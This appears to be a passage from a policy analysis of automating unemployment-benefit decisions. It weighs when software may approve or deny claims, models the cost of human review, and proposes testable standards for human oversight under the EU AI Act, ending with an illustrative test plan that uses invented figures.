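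*The Automated Administrative State*, a later legal critique, goes further, arguing that agencies hold great power because they are supposed to respond expertly to changing conditions, and that this power is hard to defend when an agency doesn't understand its own software. In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm that set Medicaid patients' hours of home care reduced them for thousands of people. Kevin De Liban, the founder of the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, successfully sued the state over it. He told Axios that for more than a year and a half, nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

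Defenders of automation can answer that manual systems also have unofficial rules. Each adjudicator in an office may have a slightly different idea of what counts as a "substantial" pay cut, and nobody consulted the public about those interpretations either. Outsiders can test code far more easily than they can test an office's habits, but they need access to it, which is why Citron wants agencies to publish the source code of most systems.

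### Errors at scale

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that when automated systems fail, the harm spreads further than when people do, the cause is harder to find, and both the individual decision and the system are harder to fix. They apply this argument to simple rule-based programs as well as to AI, which fits the record in Michigan and Australia. They put Michigan's total liability from litigation over its fraud system at $75 million, compared with the $20 million settlement in Bauserman's case.

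On the other hand, an agency can correct a program once and prevent the same error in every later claim, whereas it would have to retrain each adjudicator. Citron thinks courts overlook this when they apply *Mathews*. Suppose an expert charges $30,000 to find the fault behind one wrongful denial worth $5,000. A judge who considers only that claim will think the expert too expensive. But if the same fault would have affected 1,000 later claims, finding it saves up to $5 million.

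An unemployment agency has to learn of an error before it can fix it, and it hears about some kinds of error more than others. Citron gives an example from airport security. If a terrorist gets through, officials will study the software, but if the software flags a four-year-old, they probably won't. Similarly, unemployment payments to criminals lead to legislative hearings, while an eligible person who gives up after a wrongful denial leaves no sign of the error. An agency that corrects only the errors it hears about will gradually make its software too strict.

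De Liban told Axios that he was sympathetic to efficiency, but that states must either vet these tools properly or "use a lower-tech way of administering their programs". Vetting the software is the more useful option because low-tech administration also hurts people, as the long waits of 2020 showed.

Administrators want much the same safeguards. On The Century Foundation's 2025 panel, Michael Burke, who runs New Hampshire's unemployment program, described eight planned uses of AI, all meant to assist staff. He recommended using it to flag possible fraud for people to investigate. His agency stops a model from learning once it goes live, so that its behaviour doesn't drift from official policy. Amy Perez argued that tools affecting people's benefits should meet a higher standard of accuracy, and that agencies should not move their quality-control staff to front-line work during a surge.

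Advocates and administrators largely agree about fraud and testing, but they disagree more about routine decisions. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want people involved in individual decisions that AI makes, which would force an agency facing a million claims to make many claimants wait.

### May software grant but not deny?

One popular compromise is to let software approve claims but leave every refusal to a person, as Wisconsin did with its model for held claims. The reasoning is that a wrongful denial can do more harm than a wrongful payment of the same size. A household wrongly denied $3,000 can lose its home, while the state can spread the loss from a $3,000 wrongful payment across many employers.

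Huq objects to reviewing only unfavourable decisions, because reviewers will turn some correct refusals into wrong approvals and nobody will check the software's approvals for mistakes. He adds that welfare money paid to an undeserving person could have gone to someone in need. This point is weaker for unemployment insurance, where paying one person by mistake does not reduce anyone else's entitlement. But mistaken payments do drain the state's fund, and criminals who learn which claims the software approves can file thousands of them. An agency therefore has to confirm claimants' identities before it lets software approve anything.

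The rule also protects claimants less than it seems to. Suppose software wrongly approves a claim, and the agency notices after twelve weeks, when it has paid $4,800. If the agency demands the money back from a claimant who answered every question truthfully, she loses the benefits and owes money she has already spent. A refusal in the first week might have hurt her less. Wisconsin's law prevents such debts, but in many other states automatic approval would be harmless only if the agency waived them for honest claimants.

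Approving a claim also affects the employer. States set each employer's unemployment tax partly according to how much its former workers have drawn, so an approval can raise the employer's taxes for years. If a café owner says she fired a worker for stealing and software approves the claim anyway, it has rejected her account without anyone reading it. The tax also gives employers a reason to contest valid claims, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* (2026) calls on policymakers to "align employer incentives with worker access to benefits". That is a reason to change the tax, but not to ignore the café owner's account. Software should approve a claim only if the employer has had a fair chance to reply and has not disputed it. If the software makes a mistake, the state could spread the cost across all employers instead of charging that one.

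The most serious weakness is that a claim can go unpaid without anyone denying it. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and has enough staff to decide 600. If software starts approving 500 of them, the staff can handle the other 500 and work through the old backlog. But if the agency then cuts its staff until they can decide only 300 a week, the queue grows by 200 every week. After ten weeks, 2,000 more people are waiting, and the remaining staff would need almost seven weeks to decide their claims, even though the software has never denied one.

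The people in that queue would often have several employers, poor English or unusual reasons for leaving a job. Adjudicators would know that the software had not approved their claims, and might count that against them. An agency that adopts the rule should therefore limit how long a claim can wait and keep enough staff to meet that limit.

It isn't always obvious what counts as a denial. California's fraud software, for example, stopped payments without formally refusing any claims. So a rule that protects claimants has to cover anything that refuses, reduces or stops a payment, or creates a debt.

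With these changes, the compromise is a good starting point. Software may pay benefits on its own when nobody disputes the facts and an honest claimant won't have to repay the agency's mistakes. A person should examine the case before the agency acts against the claimant's interests, unless that person would have nothing useful to examine.

### When is a review worth its cost?

A simple model can help to identify those exceptions. Reviewing a type of decision is worthwhile if

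*p* × *c* × *H* > *R* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

where

- *p* is the probability that the software's output is wrong
- *c* is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct
- *H* is the harm done by a wrong output that nobody corrects
- *R* is the cost of a review, including the harm of any delay
- *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers change by mistake
- *K* is the harm done by each of those mistakes.

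The left side is the harm that review prevents in an average case, and the right side is the burden of review, including the errors it introduces. The table applies the model to two decisions, and all its numbers are invented.

| | Paying an undisputed layoff | Fraud finding, effective review | Fraud finding, ineffective review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrong (*p*) | 1% | 20% | 20% |
| Catch rate (*c*) | 50% | 60% | 5% |
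| Harm of an uncorrected error (*H*) | $3,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Harm that review prevents** | **$15** | **$1,200** | **$100** |
| Cost of review and delay (*R*) | $35 | $80 | $80 |
| Correct outputs changed (*f*) | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Harm of each such change (*K*) | $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total cost of review** | **$85** | **$160** | **$160** |
| Worth its cost? | No | Yes | No |

For the layoff, a fifteen-minute review costs $10 in staff time, and the delay costs the claimant about $25 in late fees and borrowing. Reviewers also wrongly refuse one in a hundred valid claims, which adds about $50 per case. Even a reviewer who caught every error and made none would prevent only $30 of harm, less than the $35 cost of the review and delay.

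For the fraud finding, an investigator spends two hours on the case, which costs $80. If she can phone the claimant and get weekly wage records from the employer, she catches 60% of the false accusations, and the review prevents far more harm than it causes. If she has to accept averaged wages as proof, as Michigan's staff did, she catches only 5% in the same two hours, and the review is no longer worth its cost. With these numbers, she has to catch more than 8% for the review to be worthwhile.

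The inequality only compares review with no review, so it can't show whether the agency should make this kind of decision at all. Even when skipping review is better than doing it, letting software make the findings alone can be worse than making none. Suppose each correct finding is worth $2,000 to the state. Without review, 100 findings would include 80 correct ones, worth $160,000, and 20 false ones that do $200,000 of harm. The agency would do better to make no findings until it had improved the software or the review.

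A recession strengthens the case for automatically paying claims from undisputed layoffs, because thousands of people are already waiting and each extra review delays payments further. Delay does not hurt a person falsely accused of fraud as long as her benefits continue. A surge in claims is therefore a poor reason to stop reviewing fraud accusations, although it may be a reason to postpone some accusations.

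The model leaves out some important things. It counts a dollar the same for a state fund as for someone with no savings, unless the agency gives the claimant's losses more weight. It puts no value on being heard, which Citron and De Liban would say people are owed even when it doesn't change the result. It also treats each case separately, although software tends to repeat its errors.

Because of that repetition, checking a sample can be worthwhile even when checking every case is not. The agency regularly sets aside a random sample of outputs for people to examine, which Martin and colleagues call a "human alongside the loop". Suppose a fault affects 2% of automatic payments, and reviewers recognise half of the errors they see. If they check 200 payments, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one error. At $10 per check, that costs $2,000, while reviewing 50,000 payments would cost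 $500,000 in staff time alone.

### Six decisions

The table shows what these arguments support for six common decisions, even where current law does not permit it. Under a strict reading of the Labor Department's 2021 letter, for example, software could not decide any of the six.

| Decision | What software may do | What a person should do |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings test | Decide, after showing the claimant her wage record | Investigate wages she says are missing |
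| Undisputed layoff | Pay | Check a random sample afterwards |
| Disputed separation | Gather and organise the facts | Question both sides and decide |
| Missed weekly requirement | Refuse the week if she confirms she missed it and the law allows no excuse | Contact people who did not answer, and judge excuses |
| Fraud finding | Flag cases to investigate | Investigate and decide |
| Appeal | Transcribe the hearing, and draft the ruling once the referee has decided | Hear the case and decide |

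The earnings test is an exception to the rule against automatic denials. If the file shows $900 in wages and the threshold is $2,500, an adjudicator looking at the same file will reach the same result, so she would catch almost no errors. The likely error is that an employer failed to report some wages, and the claimant is best placed to notice. The software should therefore list the claimant's wages by employer and quarter and ask whether anything is missing before it denies the claim. If the claimant names an employer that isn't on file, a person should take over.

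Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban would probably object, since they want people involved in individual decisions. Their objection would be convincing if many refused claimants had wages that their employers hadn't reported. This could easily happen to people wrongly treated as independent contractors. An agency could find out how common the problem is by phoning a sample of the people it had refused. If it is common, the agency should phone people in the affected groups before refusing them.

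For an undisputed layoff, the software should pay once the agency has confirmed the claimant's identity and the employer has either confirmed the layoff or missed the deadline to respond. Some employers, particularly small firms with nobody to handle the paperwork, would object that missing the deadline doesn't mean they agree. They should be able to contest the claim later, but the claimant shouldn't have to repay money she received honestly in the meantime. Evidence of widespread error or organised fraud would change this recommendation. With the invented numbers above, reviewing every payment would become worthwhile if more than about 5.5% of them were wrong.

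A disputed separation needs an adjudicator who has talked to both sides. Citron says that agencies should not automate a decision if people can plead circumstances the software could not anticipate. People often cite such circumstances when they explain why they left a job. Software can help by building a timeline and listing missing facts, but it should not recommend a result until a trial has shown that adjudicators decide more accurately with the recommendation than without it. Agencies with large backlogs may think this too cautious, because a recommendation could save time on every file, and a successful trial would prove them right. The Colorado trial of draft questions doesn't settle the matter.

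Whether software should refuse a week's benefits on its own when a claimant misses a weekly requirement depends on what she has told the agency. Suppose she reports that she did not look for work, sees a warning that this will cost her the week's $400, and confirms her answer. If 2% of refusals in such cases are wrong and a reviewer catches 30% of those, review prevents an average of $2.40 in wrongly refused benefits per case, but the five minutes of staff time it takes costs $3.33. If the law allows no excuse, the software can refuse the week's benefits on its own, provided she can easily reopen the decision.

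If she sends nothing, the agency knows much less. She may have been in hospital, or the form may have gone to an old address. If 25% of these refusals would be wrong and a phone call would prevent 60% of the errors, each call would prevent $60 of harm on average for about $10 of staff time. The agency should therefore try to reach her before it refuses her benefits for the week. A person also needs to decide whenever the law allows for a good excuse, because nobody can program every excuse into the software in advance.

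Advocates have good reason to worry about automating denials even when claimants have confirmed their answers, because states issue so many of these denials that a small error rate would produce many mistakes. If people with limited English often confirmed an answer they had misunderstood, the 2% figure would be far too low for them, and the agency should call them too.

For fraud, software should only choose which cases to investigate. The investigator should have to contact the claimant, obtain her actual weekly wages, and decide whether she meant to deceive the agency. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban consider AI ill-suited to judging intent, and Burke's recommendation from New Hampshire is consistent with this view. Officials responsible for preventing fraud may object to paying suspects during the investigation. They have a point when the evidence suggests identity theft, because the money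 will be almost impossible to recover. A short hold may be justified in those cases, as long as a person examines each one within days.

If software could judge intent more accurately than investigators in a fair test, Huq's argument from accuracy would favour using it. The agency would still have to show that its test cases had reliable answers, which is difficult when the question is what someone was thinking. It would also have to explain why a person should be found dishonest when no official was prepared to make that finding. If investigators had a low catch rate, it would be better to stop making the findings than to remove the investigators, as the model showed.

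On appeal, the referee should decide before she sees a draft ruling. Software can transcribe the hearing and find the relevant documents. Once she has recorded the result and her main reasons, it can write up the ruling for her to correct. This order keeps most of the time saved by automated drafting and prevents a draft from influencing her decision. Preventing that influence matters most on appeal, which is usually the last chance to correct a factual mistake.

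Nevada's agency does the opposite, showing referees a draft before they decide, and would probably say that the draft helps them notice evidence they had forgotten. The software could provide the same help by listing the evidence on each side without proposing a result. Nevada could also test its approach by randomly assigning appeals to referees who see a draft first or referees who decide first, then having experienced colleagues judge the rulings without knowing which group they came from. If the two groups' rulings were equally accurate, there would be little reason to object to showing the draft first.

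## How can a requirement for human oversight be made testable?

An agency can test human oversight by giving reviewers recommendations that it knows to be wrong and counting how many they correct. Most published methods for assessing compliance with the EU's AI Act check instead whether a trained reviewer exists and can override the software. Those checks are easy and worth making, but an office could pass them all while approving every wrong recommendation. The main difficulty with counting corrections is establishing which recommendations are wrong, since trained officials may disagree about a disputed claim.

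### From a phrase to a test

A requirement for "effective human oversight" can be tested only once someone has defined what would count as ineffective oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for research on human oversight, offers a starting point by defining effective oversight as oversight that reduces how often harm occurs and how severe it is, including harm that the overseers cause.

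Suppose an agency's software recommends whether to pay people whose employers fired them for misconduct, like the cook, and an adjudicator accepts or changes each recommendation. The agency could turn the phrase into a testable criterion in five steps:

1. Name the failure. An entitled person loses benefits because the adjudicator accepted a wrong recommendation to refuse them. The opposite failure also matters: the adjudicator overturns a recommendation that was right.
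2. Choose something observable. Nobody can see whether an adjudicator is alert to automation bias, but the agency can count how many wrong recommendations she corrects and how many right ones she changes.
3. Fix the comparison and the threshold. The natural comparison is the human baseline.
4. Choose the cases and the method. The agency needs recommendations that it knows to be right or wrong, and adjudicators who don't know which are which.
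5. Say what happens on failure. Otherwise the agency can record a bad result and carry on.

The third step takes some arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, *f* the share of right recommendations that adjudicators change, and *b* the error rate of adjudicators working without the software. After review, the share of wrong decisions is *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is no worse than the human baseline if

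*c* ≥ 1 − [*b* − (1 − *p*)*f*] ÷ *p*

If the software is wrong 10% of the time, adjudicators change 1% of its correct recommendations, and they would get 6% of claims wrong without it, they need to catch at least 49% of its errors to do as well with it as without it. If the software is wrong 15% of the time, they need to catch 66%. But if it is wrong only 5% of the time, they would pass this test without catching any errors. An agency that wants its adjudicators' judgment to count, or that must show under Article 22 of the GDPR that a person really decided, therefore also needs to set a minimum catch rate.

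The agency can test the fourth step by planting errors. It takes closed cases, attaches a wrong recommendation to some of them, mixes them into the ordinary queue, and intercepts the results before they reach anyone. Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), recommends something similar in its guide to Article 14, which is building a "forced error mode" into the software to test whether users trust it too much. The guide uses a system for granting social aid as an example and is not legally binding.

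Planted errors should resemble mistakes the software has really made, and they should be rare. If a third of the recommendations were wrong, adjudicators would soon notice and check more carefully than usual. In a test on a closed case, the adjudicator can't phone the claimant, though in Michigan a call was sometimes the only way to find the mistake. The agency could have a colleague play the claimant, or count an error as caught if the adjudicator asks for the fact that would have exposed it.

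With invented thresholds, the requirement might now be that adjudicators must correct at least 60% of wrong recommendations to refuse benefits and change no more than 2% of right ones. Quality staff test this every quarter with planted cases. If adjudicators miss either target, they stop seeing recommendations within five working days, and quality staff re-examine a sample of the refusals issued since they last passed. If the software was wrong 10% of the time, an office that only just met both targets would get 5.8% of these decisions wrong, compared with 6% without the software.

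### Process checks and outcome tests

Testing a requirement for human oversight can mean checking that the arrangements for oversight exist (a process check) or that they work (an outcome test). Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) provide an unusually detailed process check for the AI Act in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, with 94 checklist items and 488 guiding questions. They worked with a bank to develop it for software that ranks job applicants, so an unemployment agency would have to adapt it. They have not yet evaluated it in studies with users.

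Forty of the questions are about Article 14. They cover, for example, who is responsible for oversight, how someone can stop the system, how it logs overrides, and whether more than one person examines each case. None covers what share of the system's wrong outputs the overseers correct. A transparency question about how the supplier verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly comes closer. It lists surveys as one method, but surveys can mislead, as the adjudicators' favourable ratings did in the Colorado trial.

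*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the act's requirements to ways of verifying them. For human oversight, its checks include confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system records its actions.

Checks like these can find serious faults quickly. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, an auditor who looked for a way to leave a job seeker's payment in place would have found that the software had no such option. But an auditor learns much less about the reviewer from process checks. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four conditions that earlier researchers set for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For an adjudicator, these mean roughly that she can change the determination, knows enough about the case and the software, can act on her own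 judgment, and wants to get the decision right. An auditor can confirm causal power by trying the override function, and part of epistemic access by checking what the adjudicator's screen shows. Assessing self-control and intentions requires evidence of how she behaves with a full caseload.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare checklists with empirical tests and doubt that either is enough alone. Checklists are cheap and familiar to auditors. But it is unclear how detailed they should be, such as whether they should specify the skills an overseer needs or the longest shift she may work, and how often an agency should repeat the check. The main drawback is that an organisation can satisfy every item without reducing the risk to anyone.

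Empirical tests can show whether overseers notice and correct errors, but designing and interpreting them takes trained people. A single study may not be enough, and its results may not apply in another workplace. An organisation might also have to repeat the tests whenever it updates the software or replaces its staff.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives an unclear result. But an office whose adjudicators are well trained and have full authority to override the software would clearly pass the checklist, and so avoid the empirical test, even if they accepted everything the software proposed. A better rule would require an empirical test whenever the software affects many people or its errors could deprive someone of their livelihood.

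Cost is also less of an obstacle for an unemployment agency than for the small businesses Langer and colleagues worry about. The agency makes the same kinds of decision thousands of times a year and already has staff who score determinations every quarter. Reviewing a hundred planted cases at half an hour each would take adjudicators 50 hours, and preparing the cases would take additional time.

### Official standards

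Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, and an organisation could always claim afterwards that its own was the best possible. The EU intends to fill this gap with harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these translate legal requirements into technical specifications and help suppliers show that they comply.

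The standard on human oversight is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes how Europe's standards bodies tried to finish the main AI Act standards by the end of 2026, partly by giving the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. Several members of the responsible committee warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. The oversight draft was published in August 2026, and DIN, the German standards institute, accepted comments on it until 7 October. A harmonised standard for the AI Act took effect a week later, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, but it covers quality management.

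The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the oversight draft, includes one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause is a significant addition because Article 14 mentions only awareness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* had called empirical testing a possible "gold standard" but predicted that standards bodies would be reluctant to require such costly testing for every high-risk system. Other clauses in the draft cover overloaded reviewers and the review of outputs after the event.

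A final standard would not settle what an unemployment agency should measure. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British notice of the same draft, states that the draft is not specific to any sector and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An agency will still have to decide how many wrongful denials its reviewers may miss. If it buys the software, it should also run its own test, because the supplier's results may come from reviewers who had easier cases and more time.

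International standards are no further along. ISO/IEC consulted until February 2026 on a draft of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which is for organisations of all types. It offers guidance, so it is unlikely to give an auditor grounds for failing a system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* will include requirements for organisations that use AI, but it is at an early stage.

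### What if nobody knows the right answer?

To test accuracy or oversight, an agency needs a set of decisions known to be correct. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that legal proceedings don't have one, because the outcome of a legal procedure can only be judged through another legal procedure. In the Massachusetts night-shift case, a review board reversed the first ruling. If a court had then reversed the board, the "right" answer would have changed again even though the facts were the same.

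The paper adds that a single decision rarely shows whether automation bias influenced the reviewer. It suggests that experts examine reviewers' working conditions, including the time stamps on their decisions. An adjudicator who approved forty recommendations in forty minutes probably didn't read the files, though a slower pace wouldn't prove that she had.

This objection is weaker for tests of review than for tests of accuracy. If a tester changes the date of a warning in the software's summary, or makes the software cite a repealed rule, the recommendation contains an error no matter how a judge would decide the claim. Many parts of a real determination also have answers that don't depend on judgment, such as whether the wages add up and whether the agency contacted the employer. The objection still applies to questions such as whether the cook's lateness was misconduct. For those, an agency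 has four substitutes for a correct answer, each with its own bias.

An expert panel is the most practical way to test the requirement. The federal quality audit already uses one, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Conducting the Review* keeps its members independent by hiding the first reviewer's scores from the second. The Department concedes that the process it audits involves an "inherent degree of subjectivity", and it requires reviewers to have expertise in determinations and training in the scoring rules.

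Experts from one agency tend to share its mistakes. A panel of Michigan staff in 2014 might have approved fraud findings based on averaged wages, since that was the agency's method. Including a judge who hears appeals and a lawyer who represents claimants would reduce this bias. Panel members should also decide each case without seeing the software's answer, or automation bias could affect the reference answers. The agency should record how often members disagreed, because a single agreed score would not show this.

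Appeal outcomes carry more legal authority, but the claimants who appeal are not representative of everyone refused. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims and 100 of the refusals are wrong. If 30 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 50 of the 900 who were correctly refused, and every appeal is decided correctly, judges will reverse 37.5% of the cases they hear, although only 10% of all the refusals were wrong. A judge may also hear evidence that nobody had when the agency decided, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the adjudicator made a mistake. An agency could remove the selection bias by offering hearings to a random sample of people who did not appeal, but those hearings would be expensive and some people would decline.

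A cheaper option is to have two adjudicators decide the same claims separately and see how often they agree. This measures consistency, and people can consistently apply a wrong rule. High agreement may also mean little. If adjudicators refuse 90% of a certain type of claim, two of them choosing at random at that rate would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

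kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two adjudicators agree on 88% of the claims, kappa is only 0.33, meaning their agreement is a third of the way from the level expected by chance to perfect agreement. The rate at which adjudicators agree also limits how closely the agency can require software to match their decisions. If they agree on 80% of claims, no software can match a randomly chosen adjudicator on more than about 89%, so a target of 95% would be unreachable.

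The last substitute is to write cases from official guidance, as the researchers did with Colorado's training materials. The answers are known, but the cases are tidier than real files, and the guidance may be wrong. A test based on an outdated manual would have missed Australia's unlawful cancellations, and even the Labor Department's comparison of state laws had omissions. Test writers should start from the statute and binding appeal decisions, and use the manual only to fill gaps.

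An agency can combine these methods by using written cases for settled points of law and a panel for the rest. When the panel splits, it is fairest to accept either result and score only whether the adjudicator considered both accounts and gave a reason for her choice. The agency must also report how many cases it scored this way. If the panel agreed on only 70 of 100 claims, a score of 95% on those 70 does not measure how well adjudicators handled the other 30, where people may most need protection.

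### Six requirements as testable criteria

The table shows the same procedure applied to six legal or fairness requirements for decisions about unemployment benefits. The timeliness targets are existing federal standards, and the other numbers are examples.

| Requirement | Measurement | The system fails if | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of refusals that are wrong, and share of payments that are wrong | Either is above the human baseline | A panel decides a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answers |
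| Timeliness | Time to first payment, and time to decide each issue | Under 87% of first payments or 80% of issues are on time | Agency records, counting overdue open issues as late |
| Reasons | Share of readers who can tell which fact decided the claim and what evidence could change the result | Under 80% can do both | Former claimants read a sample of real notices with names removed |
| A chance to respond | Share of refused claimants who knew about the problem and could answer before the decision | Under 95% did | Staff phone a random sample and compare their accounts with the files |
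| Equal treatment | Wrong refusals and waiting times for each group of claimants | A gap exceeds a limit set in advance and is too large to be chance | The accuracy panel reviews extra cases from small groups |
| Effective review | Catch rate for wrong refusals, and share of right outputs that reviewers change | Under 60% caught, or over 2% changed | Planted errors in the ordinary queue |

The accuracy row separates refusals from payments because a fall in wrongful payments could mask a rise in wrongful refusals if the two were averaged. The row on responding relies on phone calls because the agency's records can show that it sent a questionnaire but not that anyone read it. Staff will fail to reach some people in the sample, and those people are also more likely to have missed the original notice. The agency should write to them or visit, and report how many it never reached.

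Equal treatment is the hardest of the six to reduce to a number. *Automation bias in the AI Act* gives an example from hiring. A supplier requires each group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails, yet an overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A larger sample would show whether the gap was a coincidence, but not whether it was unlawful, which depends on context and is ultimately for a court to decide. An agency should treat a failure on this row as a reason to investigate.

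Appeals need a separate test of quality, and a federal score already exists. According to OMB.report, a site that reproduces federal filings, the standard is for 80% of sampled appeals to earn at least 85% of the available points. Nevada could use this score in a trial of its drafting tool.

### What measurement misses, and how to game it

The cook may want someone to listen to him even if he loses. An agency could ask claimants whether they felt someone had listened, but people who won would probably give more favorable answers, and a polite adjudicator could score well while refusing valid claims. Surveys can reveal rudeness or confusion, but they can't establish that an agency treated claimants with respect, which also depends on whether anyone took their accounts seriously.

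Responsibility is also difficult to measure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a system's behaviour should be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. As an example of failure, it describes an Indian ration shop that relied on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible for refusing someone food. An auditor can check that every refusal of unemployment benefits carries an official's name, but that official may have had no say in the rules that produced the refusal.

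The measurements that do work become less reliable once people's jobs depend on them. An agency that wanted better results without better decisions could:

- tell reviewers to override more often, which raises the catch rate but also spoils correct outputs
- have the software defer every difficult claim, so that it looks accurate on the rest
- close claims as "abandoned" before they become late
- warn reviewers that a test is coming, or let them learn what planted cases look like
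- repeat a failed test until it passes.

An office with a one-in-five chance of passing a test has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, so the agency should publish every attempt.

Pairing measurements makes most of the other ways of gaming the test harder. The table limits how many correct outputs reviewers may change, so reviewers who override everything fail. It also counts undecided issues as late once they are overdue, so deferring every hard claim lowers the timeliness score. Closed claims need a separate check, such as phoning a sample of people whose claims the agency recorded as abandoned.

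*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that adjudicators practise on cases known to be wrong. This seems sensible, but they will recognise those cases if they appear in a test, so the agency needs separate sets for training and testing and should regularly replace the test cases. The paper also recommends that overriding the software not harm adjudicators' careers when they have a target for speed. If managers reward them for closing forty files a day, the test will mostly measure how much checking they can do at that pace. The agency would then have to change the quota before it could blame the adjudicators.

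Someone other than the managers who chose the software should write the planted cases and keep the answers. A state auditor or the agency's appeals division could do this. Either would need access to real files and enough independence to publish a failing result.

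## What would a test of one agency's system look like?

In this example, a fictional state agency wants a language model to recommend whether to pay or refuse benefits in each disputed separation, with an adjudicator signing every determination. The numbers below about its claims, staff, software, thresholds and costs are invented unless the text names a published source. The statistical results follow from standard formulas.

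The agency handles 500 disputed separations a week, or 26,000 a year. After fact-finding, the software reads the file and either recommends a result or defers and lists the missing facts. Ho and colleagues argue that testing should become more rigorous as the potential harm grows. They would accept a basic accuracy test and occasional spot checks for a program that turns scanned forms into text, but they want field experiments or randomised trials, followed by continuing audits, for software that decides claims. The agency's software should be tested almost as rigorously as software that decides claims, because it can recommend refusing someone's income.

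The agency writes its test plan before it sees any results. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, says such a plan should set out the sampling method, the sample size, the target accuracy and the acceptable tolerance. The agency also writes down what would stop the project.

| Stage | Claims (invented) | The agency stops if (invented thresholds) |
|---|---|---|
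| Human baseline | 800 closed claims | Experts agree on under 70% of them, or staff go wrong mainly because facts are missing |
| Closed cases | The same 800, plus 200 incomplete files | The software could be over 3 percentage points less accurate than staff, could miss over 20% of incomplete files, or defers on over 10% of complete ones |
| Silent run | 6,000 new claims over 12 weeks | The software could be over 3 points less accurate than staff on live claims |
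| Randomised pilot | 3,800 new claims over 16 weeks | Final decisions could be over 3 points less accurate than those of unaided staff, or reviewers could be catching under 60% of planted errors or spoiling over 2% of right recommendations |
| Monitoring | 100 determinations a month | Experts find 16 or more of them wrong |

"Could be" means that the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, extends past the threshold. A test that is too small counts against the software because it makes this interval wider.

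### Measuring the human baseline

The agency can't take its baseline from the federal audit, because the audit scores the quality of the determination process (US Department of Labor, *ET Handbook 301*, 2005) and its samples are too small to compare groups of claimants. At a 75% pass rate, a sample of 100 cases has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. If those cases are split evenly between two groups, the margin of error on the difference between their pass rates is 17 points. With 400 cases from each group, it falls to 6 points. The agency therefore samples extra claims from people with limited English and other small groups, then weights the results to match its real caseload.

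Two experts decide each of the 800 claims independently, without seeing the original result. Each review takes half an hour, so the experts spend 800 hours in total. They agree on 660 claims, and staff had decided 66 of those wrongly. The staff error rate on these claims is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 12.5%. The agency reports the other 140 claims separately because the experts disagreed on them.

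Few agencies have such a figure, but the Internal Revenue Service has one for its telephone help line. Ho and colleagues report that the agency reviews a random sample of recorded calls and put the accuracy of its answers on tax law at 91.4% in 2023.

While drawing the sample, the experts set aside 50 files in which staff had made a decision without a fact they needed. If these had outnumbered the wrong decisions on complete files, the agency should have abandoned the recommendation tool and looked for one that helps with fact-finding. Ho and colleagues similarly advise agencies to choose a tool only after finding out where the existing service is weakest.

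### Is the software no worse than staff on closed cases?

The agency then runs the software on the same 800 files. Before doing so, it removes the determination, the adjudicator's notes and any appeal ruling, since these would reveal the answer. It also confirms that the developer did not train the software on these claims.

The software defers on 60 of the 660 claims with an agreed answer, or 9%, which is within the limit. On the other 600, it is wrong 42 times and staff were wrong 54 times. Comparing them on the same claims keeps the software from looking accurate just because it deferred on the hard ones.

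To find the interval, the agency counts the claims that either the software or staff, but not both, got wrong. The software alone was wrong on 24 and staff alone on 36.

difference = (24 − 36) ÷ 600 = −2.0 points

margin of error = 1.96 × √[24 + 36 − (24 − 36)² ÷ 600] ÷ 600 = 2.5 points

The software's error rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.5 points lower than the staff's to 0.5 points higher. The software passes because even 0.5 points higher is within the 3-point margin. The agency can't claim the software is more accurate than staff, since the range includes no difference.

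The no-worse test requires evidence that any difference between the software and staff is small. A vendor might prefer to declare the software as good as staff if a test finds no statistically significant difference, but a small test can miss a large difference. Suppose a test has only 50 claims in each group, and staff get 10% wrong while the software gets 20% wrong. The confidence interval runs from 4 points better to 24 points worse, so the difference isn't significant even though the software made twice as many mistakes.

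The margin is partly a political choice. Software that was 3 percentage points worse than staff would produce 780 more wrong decisions a year across all 26,000 claims. The margin should be chosen by an official who answers to the public for those decisions, not by the vendor. The agency should also compare the software with staff on wrong refusals alone.

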